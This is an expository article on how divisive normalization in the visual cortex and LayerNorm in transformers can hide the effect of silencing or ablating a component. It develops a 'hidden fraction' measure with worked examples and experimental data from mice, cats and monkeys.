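# Divisive normalization in cortex and LayerNorm in transformers: how far each hides the loss of a silenced part

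## Silencing a part, and why a rescaling step can mask the loss

In divisive normalization, a neural circuit divides each neuron's response by the pooled activity of a group of neurons. In *Normalization as a canonical neural computation*, Carandini and Heeger (2011) proposed that brains repeat this computation across many regions and senses. LayerNorm (layer normalization) is a comparable step in transformers, the neural networks behind current language models. It divides a vector of activations by a measure of that vector's size.

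Researchers often learn what a neuron or network component does by switching it off and observing the output. Divisive normalization and LayerNorm both complicate this method. If the silenced part also contributed to the divisor, the divisor shrinks, so the remaining parts come out larger than before and the output can look less damaged than it is.

### The inference from silencing

*Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits* points out that much of what neuroscientists know about what each part of the cortex does comes from loss-of-function studies. The earliest evidence came from patients. In the nineteenth century, Broca and Wernicke traced language disorders to damage in particular places. In the twentieth, Brenda Milner and colleagues studied H.M., who could barely form new memories after surgeons removed part of his medial temporal lobe, mainly the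 hippocampus. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* uses his case to set out the argument that a dysfunction after restricted damage is grounds for concluding that the damaged region had a crucial role in the intact brain.

Experimenters have since cut tissue out, cooled it or injected drugs into it. They now also use optogenetics, in which a genetic change makes chosen neurons sensitive to light. The light can suppress those neurons directly, through pumps and channels in the cell membrane, or it can excite inhibitory neurons, which then suppress the cells around them. *Fast and reversible neural inactivation in macaque cortex* uses the second method. All of these methods are usually called "silencing", although the silence is often partial. In *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals* (2021), Andrei, Debes and colleagues shone light on the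 visual cortex of monkeys, and firing at the lit site fell by about 25 percent.

Andrei and colleagues also describe the usual reasoning. If silencing a population of neurons impairs behaviour, researchers conclude that the population helps to cause that behaviour. This assumes that the surrounding tissue works more or less as before. Researchers also infer that a part matters little if silencing it has little effect.

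People who study transformers reason in the same way and call the operation ablation. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), Michel and colleagues introduced the removal of single attention heads, the small units that move information between words in a transformer, in 2019. They tested the 144 heads of BERT, an early language model, and found that most contributed very little to performance. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) list work that now depends on such inferences, including the search for circuits inside models and tests of whether a model has unlearned something.

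Neuroscientists recognize that the reverse inference, that a part matters little because silencing it has little effect, is weaker. In mice, silencing either of two forelimb motor areas impaired performance less than silencing both together, even when the combined silencing used weaker light. *The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action* suggests that other areas may have compensated or that the two areas may do the same job. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* likewise urges caution in interpreting experiments where inactivation doesn't affect behaviour. A large effect can also mislead. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* describes a songbird experiment in which the deficit during acute inactivation of one forebrain region could be attributed to a disturbance in a second region downstream. The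 behaviour recovered once the downstream region had adjusted its activity.

A divisor adds another reason for a small effect. It requires no backup area and no duplicated function, only arithmetic.

### A toy case

Suppose that three parts contribute 5, 3 and 2 to an output, and that a final step divides each contribution by their sum, 10. The parts then have shares of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, which total 1. Removing the part that contributes 2 lowers the sum to 8. The first part's share rises from 0.50 to 0.625 and the second's from 0.30 to 0.375, so the total is still 1. Anyone who measured only the total would conclude that the missing part did nothing. They would reach the same conclusion after removing the part that contributes 5, even though it supplied half of the original sum.

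If the divisor is held at 10 instead, the survivors add up to 0.80, and the loss of 0.20 is visible. In this control, called a frozen divisor, the experimenter removes the part but keeps the divisor at its original value. This is easy in a transformer because software can record every normalization denominator on an intact run and replay it during the ablated one, as in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026). Nobody has an equally direct way to hold a cortical divisor fixed.

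The rescaling restores only the overall size. The two remaining parts are still in the ratio of 5 to 3. If the removed part carried information that the others lacked, that information is lost regardless of the total.

### The two real divisors

Cortical neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and experimenters usually express a neuron's response in spikes per second. In the primary visual cortex, or V1, where visual signals first reach the cortex, a typical neuron responds best to an edge of one orientation at one place in the image. The inputs that make a neuron respond are called its drive. In the normalization model, a neuron's response is its drive divided by the sum of a constant and the total activity of a group of neurons called the normalization pool. The constant, σ, is called the semisaturation constant and sets how strong the drive must be before the pool dominates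 the divisor. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* compares the operation to normalizing the length of a vector.

This description fits a transformer almost literally. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) at each token's position. Attention heads bring in information from other positions, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers transform each position separately. Each of these components adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it, so the vector is a running sum, called the residual stream. After the last layer, LayerNorm divides the residual stream by its scale S, the standard deviation of the vector's entries at that position. (RMSNorm, the variant in the LLaMA models, uses the root mean square.) A final matrix turns the result into logits, one score for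 each token that might come next. A higher logit makes a token more probable. Most transformers also normalize before each attention and MLP layer, but the final normalization is the easiest to reason about because only the calculation of the logits follows it.

Since the residual stream is a sum, a logit can be split into contributions from each component. A component's direct effect is the part of its contribution that doesn't pass through later components. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use the direct effect to measure how much a model appears to make up for an ablation. They subtract the change in the ablated head's direct effect from the change in the logit and call the remainder self-repair. In their example, ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit lowers that logit by only 0.2, so the self-repair is 0.3.

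Later components can supply some of that 0.3. Rushing and Nanda describe a case where a late component cancels 70 percent of what an earlier one writes. Ablating the earlier component may stop the cancelling too, so the logit drops by much less than the direct effect would suggest. A fall in the LayerNorm scale can also contribute, even if every later component behaves as before.

### What an ablation writes in place of a component

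A neuron is naturally off when it does not fire, but a transformer component has no natural off state, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) notes. An ablation therefore has to replace the component's output with something, and there are three common choices.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. It is simple, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) warns that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), for instance, averages over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position. Resample ablation runs the model on a second, independently drawn input and inserts the component's output from that run.

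Zero ablation removes a part's entire output. Mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies from input to input, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), which prefers them because they keep the model closer to its ordinary activations. If a head added the same vector on every input, zero ablation would remove that vector, but mean ablation would leave it unchanged.

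The choice of replacement can greatly change a result. One experiment in *Through the Looking Glass* kept only the components its method had selected for a prediction and replaced all the others. The prediction survived in 33 percent of cases with zeros, 5 percent with means and 3 percent with resampled outputs. When the experiment replaced the selected components instead, results for the three choices differed by only seven percentage points. The replacement can also change the divisor, because zeros, a mean and an output from an unrelated text can leave residual streams of quite different lengths.

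### The hidden fraction

Comparing a cortical divisor with LayerNorm requires a measure that does not depend on spikes or logits. The expected loss is the loss that silencing a part would cause if the divisor stayed frozen. The hidden fraction, H, is the share of that loss that disappears when the divisor is recomputed.

Call whatever the experimenter measures the readout. It may be a logit or the summed firing of some neurons. Call anything that feeds it a contributor, and suppose that the silenced contributor supplied a share q of it. (Where the silencing is partial, q is the share that actually went missing.) With the divisor frozen, the readout falls to 1 − q of its old value, and the expected loss is q. Let g, the rescaling factor, be the old divisor over the new one, so that a g above 1 means that the survivors are larger after the silencing. With the divisor free to change, the readout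 becomes (1 − q)g of its old value. The difference between the two outcomes is (1 − q)g − (1 − q), or (1 − q)(g − 1), and dividing by the expected loss gives

H = (1 − q)(g − 1) / q

In the toy case q is 0.2 and g is 10/8, or 1.25, so H = 0.8 × 0.25 / 0.2 = 1. The division hides the whole loss. Other divisors give other answers for the same q of 0.2:

| Divisor, before and after silencing | g | Readout left, divisor frozen | Readout left, divisor recomputed | H |
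|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not depend on the silenced part | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Sum of the parts plus a fixed 10 (20, then 18) | 1.11 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Sum of the parts (10, then 8) | 1.25 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Counts the silenced part twice (12, then 8) | 1.50 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 2 |
| Rises after silencing (9, then 10) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 | −0.4 |

The experimenter sees the full loss at H = 0 and none of it at H = 1. If H is above 1, silencing the part raises the readout, so a part that supported the output appears to have suppressed it. A negative H means the divisor rose and the measurement overstates the loss. This can happen in a transformer when the removed vector pointed against the rest of the residual stream, so the sum is longer without it. It could happen in cortex if silencing some neurons released others in the pool from inhibition.

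If silencing removes a share p of the divisor, then g = 1/(1 − p) and H = [p/(1 − p)] / [q/(1 − q)]. So H equals 1 when the part's share of the divisor, p, matches its share of the readout, q, and exceeds 1 when p is larger than q. A constant in the divisor lowers p and therefore H.

Rushing and Nanda derive the same relation for LayerNorm. They show that when a head's output reaches only the final residual stream, ablating the head changes the logit by (S/S′ − 1) times its original value plus S/S′ times the change in the head's direct effect, where S and S′ are the scales before and after ablation. If the head's direct effect is a share q of the logit and drops to zero, the new logit is (1 − q)g times the old one, where g = S/S′.

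A g very close to 1 can still matter. If two logits are 10 apart, a g of 1.02 adds 0.2 to the gap. If the ablated head had supplied 1 logit of that gap, q is 0.1 and H is 0.18, so the rescaling hides 18% of the loss. If it had supplied 0.2, q is 0.02 and H is 0.98, so the same rescaling hides nearly all of the loss. As q approaches zero, H can become very large without meaning much. If a part opposed the readout, q is negative and the interpretations above no longer apply.

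The measure also needs a readout with a sensible zero. Firing rates have one, but logits need some care because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Rushing and Nanda therefore shift the logits so that they average zero. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, use the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong name. They too compute the expected loss at the normalization scale of the intact run, but their H is the harm that remains at the output, not the hidden fraction.

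### What counts as instantaneous

H describes an instantaneous effect that involves no learning and no change in the connections between neurons. In a transformer, it occurs within a single forward pass, the computation from input text to logits, during which the model's weights stay fixed. In cortex, it occurs within the response itself, over tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Andrei and colleagues, for example, used a visual stimulus that lasted 300 milliseconds. Activity fell after about 31 milliseconds in neurons at the lit site, and after about 93 milliseconds in suppressed neurons some 300 micrometres away, which the light did not reach.

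Cortical neurons can also recover slowly from a lasting change in input by adjusting the strength of their synapses until their firing returns towards its usual level. *Excitatory-Inhibitory Homeostasis and Diaschisis* reports that this synaptic scaling takes hours to days in rodents. In the mouse whisker cortex, *Time-course and mechanisms of homeostatic plasticity* reports one component of a depressed response at a ratio of 0.40 on the third day and 0.70 by the seventh. Homeostatic recovery may hide a loss very thoroughly, but it does so by changing the circuit, and H leaves it out.

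Some compensation falls between these extremes. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation* found that the bias from silencing a parietal area in monkeys faded over a few hundred trials within a session, and again across sessions on different days. Both changes are too slow to be the effect of a divisor. The same paper cites an earlier experiment on the motion area MT in which compensation began within a single trial. That is fast enough for a divisor, but the rest of the brain might instead have begun to rely on other neurons.

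## The cortical normalization equation and what it predicts when a neuron falls silent

Early models of V1 assumed that one type of neuron there, the simple cell, took a weighted sum of the light on its receptive field (the patch of the image that can drive it) and fired when the sum was positive. Doubling an image's contrast, the difference between its light and dark parts, should then double the response, and two patterns together should produce the sum of their separate responses. Real cells often violate both predictions. Heeger (1992), in *Normalization of cell responses in cat striate cortex*, kept the weighted sum but let the cells inhibit one another, which in effect normalizes their responses with respect to contrast. His model explained significantly more of the existing recordings.

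Carandini, Heeger and Movshon (1997), in *Linearity and Normalization in Simple Cells of the Macaque Primary Visual Cortex*, then applied the model to macaques, where the linear account also failed at high contrast. In their later review, Carandini and Heeger describe the same computation far outside V1. In the fruit fly's antennal lobe, an early relay for smell, an odour that does not excite a given neuron still weakens its response to an odour that does, and the same kind of equation fits the data. The mechanisms seem to differ between species and brain regions, so Carandini and Heeger argue that the common element is the computation.

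### The equation

In its basic form, the response R of neuron i is

R_i = γD_i^n / (σ^n + Σ_j D_j^n)

D_i is the neuron's drive, which is the weighted sum of its inputs before division, or zero if that sum is negative. The exponent n exaggerates differences between drives. At n = 2, a neuron with twice the drive has four times the numerator. Carandini and Heeger give a range of 1.0 to 3.5 for V1 neurons, with an average of about 2. The sum Σ_j D_j^n runs over every neuron j in the normalization pool, including neuron i. The semisaturation constant σ has the same units as the drive and prevents division by zero when nothing drives the pool. The constant γ sets the overall scale of the responses.

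If P is the pool sum, Σ_j D_j^n, the responses of the whole pool add up to γP/(σ^n + P). This total is half of γ when P equals σ^n, and it approaches γ as the drive grows but never reaches it. Most of what follows depends on how close the total is to γ.

The equation describes the response after it has settled. Heeger (1993) worked out the model's dynamics and found that its cells take time to become fully normalized after a stimulus appears. They first fire a burst, which is shorter at high contrast than at low contrast.

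### Saturation, suppression and averaging

Experimenters usually test the model with gratings, patterns of parallel light and dark bars. Raising a grating's contrast c multiplies every drive by the same factor, so each neuron's response is proportional to c^n/(c50^n + c^n), where c50 is the contrast that produces half of the maximum response. Busse, Wade and Carandini (2009), in *Representation of Concurrent Stimuli by Population Activity in Visual Cortex*, measured this curve in 75 individual neurons in cat V1. The median c50 was 20 percent and the median exponent n was 2.2. With a c50 of 20 percent and n rounded to 2, the response is 0.20 of its maximum at 10 percent contrast, 0.50 at 20 percent, 0.80 at 40 percent and 0.94 at 80 percent. Each doubling of contrast multiplies the response by a smaller factor, from 2.5 for the first doubling to less than 1.2 for the last.

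Neurons saturate as contrast rises even when the grating has an orientation that suits them poorly and they fire far below their maximum rate. A divisor can explain this because it grows with the grating's contrast whatever orientation the neuron prefers. A limit on how fast the neuron can fire would only explain leveling off near the maximum rate.

The divisor also explains how a stimulus that evokes no response from a neuron on its own can reduce the neuron's response to another stimulus. If a neuron responds to vertical gratings, adding a horizontal grating, called a mask, contributes nothing to its numerator but drives other neurons in the pool. The model's response is then proportional to c_t^n/(c50^n + c_t^n + c_m^n), where c_t is the contrast of the vertical test grating and c_m that of the mask. With the same round numbers, a 20 percent test grating alone produces 0.50 of the maximum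 response, and adding a 40 percent mask reduces that to 0.17. The neuron behaves as if σ had risen, so the test grating needs more contrast to produce the same response.

Now suppose that the second grating drives the neuron slightly. Let n be 1 and σ be 10, and let the preferred grating have a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.2, both at a contrast of 50. Alone, the preferred grating produces 50/60, or 0.83, and the second produces 10/60, or 0.17. Together they produce 60/110, or 0.55. The second grating excites the neuron when shown alone but lowers its response when the preferred grating is present, an effect that Carandini, Heeger and Movshon recorded in macaque neurons. The combined response is much closer to the average of the two responses, 0.50, than to their sum, 1.00. If σ were zero, it would equal the average, and if σ were very large, it would approach the sum.

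Averaging no longer describes the response when the contrasts are unequal. Busse and colleagues also recorded with a grid of 100 electrodes in the V1 of anaesthetized cats and described the population's response to two superimposed gratings as a weighted sum of its responses to each. Weights of 1 would mean no suppression, and weights of 0.5 a plain average. In one experiment, two gratings at 12 percent contrast received weights of 0.77 each. When one of them rose to 50 percent, its weight was 0.92 and the other's fell to 0.02. The weaker grating then contributed almost nothing to the population's response, although it produced a large response when shown alone. The same normalization model fitted both cases. *The normalization model predicts responses in the human visual cortex* describes similar behavior that can occur in higher visual areas, citing monkey recordings in category-selective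 regions where the stronger stimulus often determines the entire response.

### Taking terms out of the divisor

A mask adds terms to the divisor, whereas silencing a neuron should remove that neuron's term if the term depends on its spikes. This is reasonable to assume if the pool's own activity feeds the divisor, as in *A recurrent circuit implements normalization, simulating the dynamics of V1 activity* (Heeger and Zemlianova, 2020), but not if the divisor comes from inputs that the silencing doesn't affect.

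Suppose the silenced neurons supplied a share f of the pool sum. The divisor falls from σ^n + P to σ^n + (1 − f)P, so the rescaling factor for every survivor is

g = (σ^n + P) / (σ^n + (1 − f)P)

Let the readout be the summed response of the whole pool. Each neuron's share of that sum is the same as its share of P, so with a frozen divisor the readout would lose f. With the divisor recomputed, the readout goes from γP/(σ^n + P) to γ(1 − f)P/(σ^n + (1 − f)P). The second expression divided by the first gives the fraction that remains, and subtracting this from 1 gives

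loss = fσ^n / (σ^n + (1 − f)P)

The hidden fraction, 1 − loss/f, is then

H = (1 − f)P / (σ^n + (1 − f)P)

When f = 0.1, silencing the same neurons causes a much smaller loss under a strong stimulus than under a weak one. If the drive is strong, with P = 9σ^n, the loss is 0.1/(1 + 8.1), or about 1.1 percent instead of 10, and H is about 0.89. If the drive is weak, with P = σ^n/9, the loss is 0.1/(1 + 0.1), or about 9.1 percent, and H is about 0.09.

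The cat recordings allow a rough translation into contrast. If the curve of a single neuron reflects the divisor, then P/σ^n equals (c/c50)^n. With the median values from Busse and colleagues, a c50 of 20 percent and an exponent of 2.2, the prediction is as follows:

| Grating contrast | P/σ^n | Loss with a tenth of the pool silent | H | Loss with half of the pool silent | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
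| 7% | 0.11 | 9.1% | 0.09 | 47% | 0.05 |
| 20% | 1 | 5.3% | 0.47 | 33% | 0.33 |
| 54% | 9 | 1.1% | 0.89 | 9.1% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 34.5 | 0.3% | 0.97 | 2.7% | 0.95 |

At full contrast, then, silencing half of the pool would reduce its summed response by less than 3 percent. This also suggests a test. If a divisor hides the loss, silencing the same neurons should remove a large share of the summed response to a faint grating but very little of the response to a strong one. A backup area that took over the work wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

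For a small loss, H is close to P/(σ^n + P), the pool's response as a fraction of its maximum. An experimenter could therefore estimate H from an ordinary contrast curve before silencing anything. For example, a population responding at 80 percent of its maximum should hide about 80 percent of a small loss.

Silencing a fraction f of the pool lowers the summed response just as a fainter stimulus would, by replacing P with (1 − f)P in the formula. With an exponent of 2.2, silencing a tenth of the pool is equivalent to lowering the contrast by about 5 percent of its value, for instance from 50 percent to just under 48, and silencing half is equivalent to lowering it by 27 percent. The equivalence applies only to the sum, because each surviving neuron responds more strongly than before, not more weakly, as it would to a fainter grating.

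These figures are probably too high for a readout that sums many neurons. Busse and colleagues found that the population's contrast curve was much shallower than most single neurons' curves, with an exponent of 1.0 and a c50 of 22 percent. Individual neurons differed widely in c50, so at almost any contrast some were still far from saturation. With the population's values, P/σ^n is only 4.5 at full contrast, and H for a tenth of the pool is 0.80 instead of 0.97.

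A large g doesn't guarantee a large H. If the two superimposed gratings from earlier (50 and 12 percent contrast, with n = 2 and a c50 of 20 percent) each drive a separate group of neurons, silencing every neuron that responds to the stronger grating removes about 95 percent of the pool sum. The neurons that respond to the weaker grating should then fire 5.6 times as strongly, just as if the experimenter had removed the stronger grating. Yet H is only 0.26, because these neurons had contributed so little that even this increase replaces only about a quarter of the loss.

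### Losses that remain visible

As in the toy case, surviving neurons that share a divisor keep the same response ratios, R_i/R_k = D_i^n/D_k^n, when another neuron is silenced. Therefore, none of them acquires the silenced neuron's tuning (its pattern of preference across stimuli).

A downstream neuron may take 90 percent of its input from neurons that supply only 10 percent of P, so that q is 0.9 and f is 0.1. If those neurons fall silent at P = 9σ^n, g is 1.10. The remaining tenth of the input rises to 0.11 of the original total, so the readout loses 89 percent instead of 90, and H is about 0.01. A stronger stimulus hardly helps, because g can never exceed 1/(1 − f), which is 1.11 here.

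The reverse arrangement raises the readout. If the downstream neuron takes only 5 percent of its input from the same silenced cells, the other 95 percent grows by a factor of 1.10 and its total input rises by about 4 percent, which gives an H of about 1.9. Before they were silenced, the cells both excited this neuron and inhibited it through the divisor.

Division makes the error larger in some readouts. Neurons in the motion area MT prefer different directions, and Carandini and Heeger describe how a weighted sum of their firing rates can estimate the direction of movement, so long as the rates always add up to the same constant. Suppose three neurons prefer −10, 0 and +10 degrees, with shares of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. The estimate is 0 degrees. Silencing the +10 neuron with the divisor frozen moves the estimate to −2.5 degrees. If the division restores the total to 1, the remaining neurons'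 shares become 0.33 and 0.67 and the estimate moves to −3.3 degrees. Total activity is then the same as before the silencing, but the error in direction is a third larger than with the divisor frozen. Testing how well the animal judges direction might reveal damage that a measurement of total firing would miss.

The ratios stay fixed only if the division acts on each neuron's response as a whole. In *Sensory noise predicts divisive reshaping of receptive fields*, Chalk, Masset and colleagues (2017) argue that it instead acts on each input separately, because the variability of sensory signals grows with their strength. They show that with such noise, a neuron estimates its stimulus best if it divides each input by the amount that other neurons' activity predicts for that input, then adds up the results. In their simulations, a mask both shrank a neuron's response and shifted its tuning away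 from the mask, much as researchers had observed in cat V1.

Silencing a neuron would presumably undo such a shift. Neurons that shared its inputs would regain them, and their tuning would move towards its preference. A population like this could hide some of the loss that a common divisor does not hide. But the model describes what neurons ought to do given noisy inputs, and its responses to simple stimuli look the same as the standard equation's, so ordinary experiments with gratings may not distinguish the two.

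### Pools with unequal weights

Neurons don't necessarily share one divisor. Carandini and Heeger allow each neuron its own set of pool weights, so that the pool sum for neuron i becomes P_i = Σ_j w_ij D_j^n, where w_ij is the weight of neuron j in the pool of neuron i. Each survivor then loses its own share, f_i, and has its own rescaling factor:

g_i = (σ^n + P_i) / (σ^n + (1 − f_i)P_i)

The general formula for H still works if g is the average of the survivors' factors, weighted by each survivor's contribution to the readout. But the ratios between the survivors' responses can now change. A neuron's response rises more if its pool contained many of the silenced cells than if it contained few, and doesn't rise at all if the neuron was too far away to have any in its pool.

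Models of suppression within the receptive field have usually given all nearby neurons equal weight. In *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex*, Burg, Cadena and colleagues (2021) estimated the weights from recordings of 166 V1 neurons in two awake monkeys, which kept their eyes still while natural images and textures appeared for 60 milliseconds each. Their model passes an image through 32 filters, some of which came to respond to edges of a particular orientation. It raises each filter's output to a power and divides it by a constant plus a weighted sum of all the filters' outputs at the same place. A last stage combines the results into a predicted spike count for each neuron. This stage can only add, so it cannot produce suppression. They fitted the filters, the exponents and the weights in the divisor together.

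In the resulting pools, filters whose preferred orientations lay within 45 degrees of each other contributed 1.5 times as much to each other's divisors as filters further apart. When orientation differences were divided into smaller ranges, the most similar filters contributed 2.3 times as much as those at right angles. The exponents averaged 1.61. Burg and colleagues measured each contribution as the weight multiplied by the filter's activity, averaged over images, and that product also determines f_i.

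How much do the unequal weights matter? The models can be compared by how much of the variation in spike counts they explain, once the random variation between repeats of the same image is set aside:

| Model | Explainable variance explained |
|---|---|
| No divisor | 46.6% |
| Divisor with equal weights | 48.9% |
| Divisor with learned weights | 49.6% |
| Three-layer neural network | 52.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from having a divisor at all, and the learned weights add only 0.7 points. The preference for similar orientations appeared in all ten of the best versions of the model, each started from different random values, so it is probably not an accident of one fit. But the three-layer network still performs better, so V1 also does things that this divisor leaves out. The weights also belong to filters in the model, not to identified neurons. And since the images mostly covered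 only the receptive field, they provide little evidence about suppression from further away.

Suppose the pool consists only of oriented filters, with weights tuned so that similar orientations supply 60 percent of a neuron's pool sum and dissimilar ones 40 percent. An experimenter then silences half of the neurons that prefer orientations within 45 degrees of vertical. The surviving near-vertical neurons lose 30 percent of their pool sums, and neurons that prefer horizontal lose 20 percent. At P_i = 9σ^n, responses rise by a factor of 1.37 in the near-vertical group and 1.22 in the horizontal group. A readout that sums the near-vertical neurons loses about 32 percent, compared with 50 percent if the divisor stayed fixed, so H is 0.37. With equal weights, every survivor would lose 25 percent of its pool sum and H would be 0.29. Tuned pools therefore hide somewhat more of the loss than equally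 weighted ones from the readouts that depend most on the silenced neurons, but far from all of it.

The weights may not be constant either. *Perceptual resolution of ambiguity* refers to recent models in which they adapt to task and context. Burg and colleagues used recordings from monkeys that only had to hold their gaze, so the monkeys' pools may differ from those of an animal making a decision about what it sees.

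### How strongly real neurons normalize

All the worked cases depend on P/σ^n, and neurons vary widely in how strongly they normalize. Zayyad, Maunsell and MacLean (2023), in *Normalization in mouse primary visual cortex*, measured the strength of normalization in awake mice using two gratings at right angles, each at 50 percent contrast. Their index is (R₁ + R₂ − R₁₂)/(R₁ + R₂ + R₁₂), where R₁ and R₂ are a neuron's responses to each grating alone and R₁₂ is its response to both together. The index is 0 if the neuron adds the two responses and 0.33 if it averages them.

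The median index was 0.15 among the 341 neurons they recorded by calcium imaging, which detects activity through changes in fluorescence. The middle half ranged from 0.03 to 0.25. Electrode recordings from 63 units (single neurons or small clusters) in other mice gave a median of 0.13, with the middle half between −0.01 and 0.26. So the typical mouse neuron lies a little under halfway between adding and averaging. At least a quarter of the electrode-recorded units showed no suppression by this measure. Zayyad and colleagues give a median of about 0.2 for macaque MT.

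We can use the equation to estimate H from the index if the two gratings drive the pool equally and their effects on the numerator add. If x is P/σ^n for one grating, the response to both gratings is (1 + x)/(1 + 2x) times the sum of the separate responses, so the index is x/(2 + 3x). For a small loss with one grating on the screen, H is x/(1 + x).

| Recording | Index | P/σ^n | H for a small loss |
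|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse V1, imaging, lower quartile | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Mouse V1, electrodes, median | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Mouse V1, imaging, median | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Macaque MT, median | about 0.2 | about 1 | about 0.5 |
| Mouse V1, imaging, upper quartile | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.67 |

For the median mouse neuron, then, a divisor would hide about a third of a small loss. Because of the spread across neurons, the survivors' responses would rise by different amounts. If a tenth of the pool fell silent, a neuron at the upper quartile would respond about 7 percent more strongly, and one at the lower quartile less than 1 percent more strongly.

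The cat data suggest much more hiding. At the same 50 percent contrast, the single-neuron curves of Busse and colleagues imply an H of 0.88 for a small loss, and their population curve implies 0.69. Some of the difference may be between species, since Zayyad and colleagues also suspect that mouse V1 normalizes less than macaque V1. But the two estimates rest on different measurements, and both may be too high because the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the eye and V1, normalize visual signals before the cortex receives them. Contrast curves and responses to paired gratings reflect the combined effect of all these stages, whereas silencing cortical neurons can reduce only the part of the divisor those neurons supply.

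## Which circuits supply the cortical divisor, and how fast they act

The normalization equation gives the size of the divisor but doesn't identify the cells that produce it. In an intact brain, quite different circuits can give the same responses to gratings and masks. But when an experimenter silences a neuron, the effect on the divisor depends on the circuit.

If the divisor depends only on signals arriving from the thalamus, which contains the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), the circuit is feedforward. Those signals might drive inhibitory neurons in V1, or they might already be normalized when they reach V1. In either case, silencing an excitatory neuron in V1 doesn't alter the incoming signals, so the divisor stays the same, g is 1 and H is 0.

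If the spikes of V1 neurons drive the divisor, either through nearby inhibitory neurons or through a loop through other areas, the circuit is recurrent. Silencing a neuron then removes its term from the pool sum, and the responses of the remaining neurons rise as the equation predicts.

A real divisor may be partly feedforward and partly recurrent. Let k be the share of the pool sum P that depends on cortical spikes. If a fraction f of the pool falls silent, the pool sum drops by kfP instead of fP, and the hidden fraction becomes

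H = (1 − f)kP / (σ^n + (1 − kf)P)

With a tenth of the pool silent and a strong stimulus (P = 9σ^n), the results are:

| Share of the pool sum that depends on cortical spikes (k) | H |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.89 |

For a small loss, H is k times the value for a fully recurrent divisor. The paired-grating recordings suggested an H of about 0.35 for the median mouse neuron. If half of that neuron's divisor came from cortical spikes, its H would be about 0.18.

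### Division inside a single neuron

Any such circuit must at some point reduce a neuron's firing by a factor. An early proposal located the division in the cell membrane. A neuron's voltage depends on the current flowing into it and on its conductance, which measures how easily charge leaks out again. Some inhibitory synapses open channels that add conductance but hardly any current when the neuron is near its resting voltage. This is shunting inhibition. If I is the input current, the voltage above rest settles at

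V = I / (G_leak + G_shunt)

The formula resembles the normalization equation, with the leak conductance G_leak in place of σ^n and the shunt conductance G_shunt in place of the pool sum.

However, other neurons receive spikes, not this voltage. In a simple model, a neuron charges up from rest to a threshold V_T, fires, and starts again from rest. During strong firing its voltage averages about half the threshold, so the shunt drains a current of about G_shunt V_T/2 however strong the input is. The firing rate is then approximately

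rate ≈ I/(C V_T) − (G_leak + G_shunt)/(2C)

where C is the membrane's capacitance, the charge needed to raise its voltage by one unit. The shunt appears only in the second term, so it subtracts from the firing rate instead of dividing it.

For example, take a model neuron with a capacitance of 200 picofarads, a threshold 15 millivolts above rest and a leak of 10 nanosiemens. An input of 400 picoamperes makes it fire 106 times a second, and an input of 800 makes it fire 241 times. Adding a shunt of 10 nanosiemens lowers these rates to 72 and 213. The shunt removes roughly the same number of spikes per second in both cases, 34 and 28, but the proportion removed falls from 32 to 12 percent, whereas a divisor would remove the same proportion from both.

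In real neurons, inhibition on the same part of a dendrite as the excitation shifts the curve relating input to firing rate, while inhibition near the cell body also lowers the curve's maximum. If excitation and inhibition increase together, their average currents can cancel while the neuron's conductance and the random fluctuations in its input both grow. The extra conductance shifts the curve, and the fluctuations flatten it by letting the neuron fire even when its average input is below threshold. In the right proportion, the two effects approximately divide the firing rate.

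Neither mechanism determines k. Signals from the thalamus or spikes from other cortical neurons could drive either a shunt or a balanced barrage of excitation and inhibition, so identifying the source of the suppression requires separate evidence.

### Spikes from elsewhere in V1

Experimenters can test whether cortical spikes feed the divisor by adding spikes without changing the image. Sato, Häusser and Carandini (2014) did this in anaesthetized mice in *Distal connectivity causes summation and division across mouse visual cortex*. They made pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, in one hemisphere sensitive to light. Some of these neurons send axons to the other hemisphere. A 2-millisecond laser pulse on the far ends of those axons set off spikes that travelled backwards to the cell bodies, activating a small region of V1. The experimenters recorded from other sites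 in the same V1 while showing the mice flickering noise at various contrasts.

With no visual stimulus, the added spikes excited many of the distant sites. At contrasts of 25 or 50 percent they suppressed the same sites. A modified normalization equation described both effects:

R(c) = (c^n + pL) / (c50^n + c^n + qL)

Here c is the contrast, L the strength of the laser stimulation, p the amount of excitation that the added spikes provide, and q the amount they add to the divisor. The equation explained an average of 96.4 percent of the variance in the responses at 103 sites. When the experimenters reduced the laser's power from 100 to 25 milliwatts, they could fit the new responses by changing L alone, from 1 to 0.54.

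The image was the same with and without the laser, so the suppression must have come from the added spikes. This is good evidence that k is above zero, but it doesn't give the value of k, because a synchronized burst of artificial spikes may cause more suppression than ordinary activity does.

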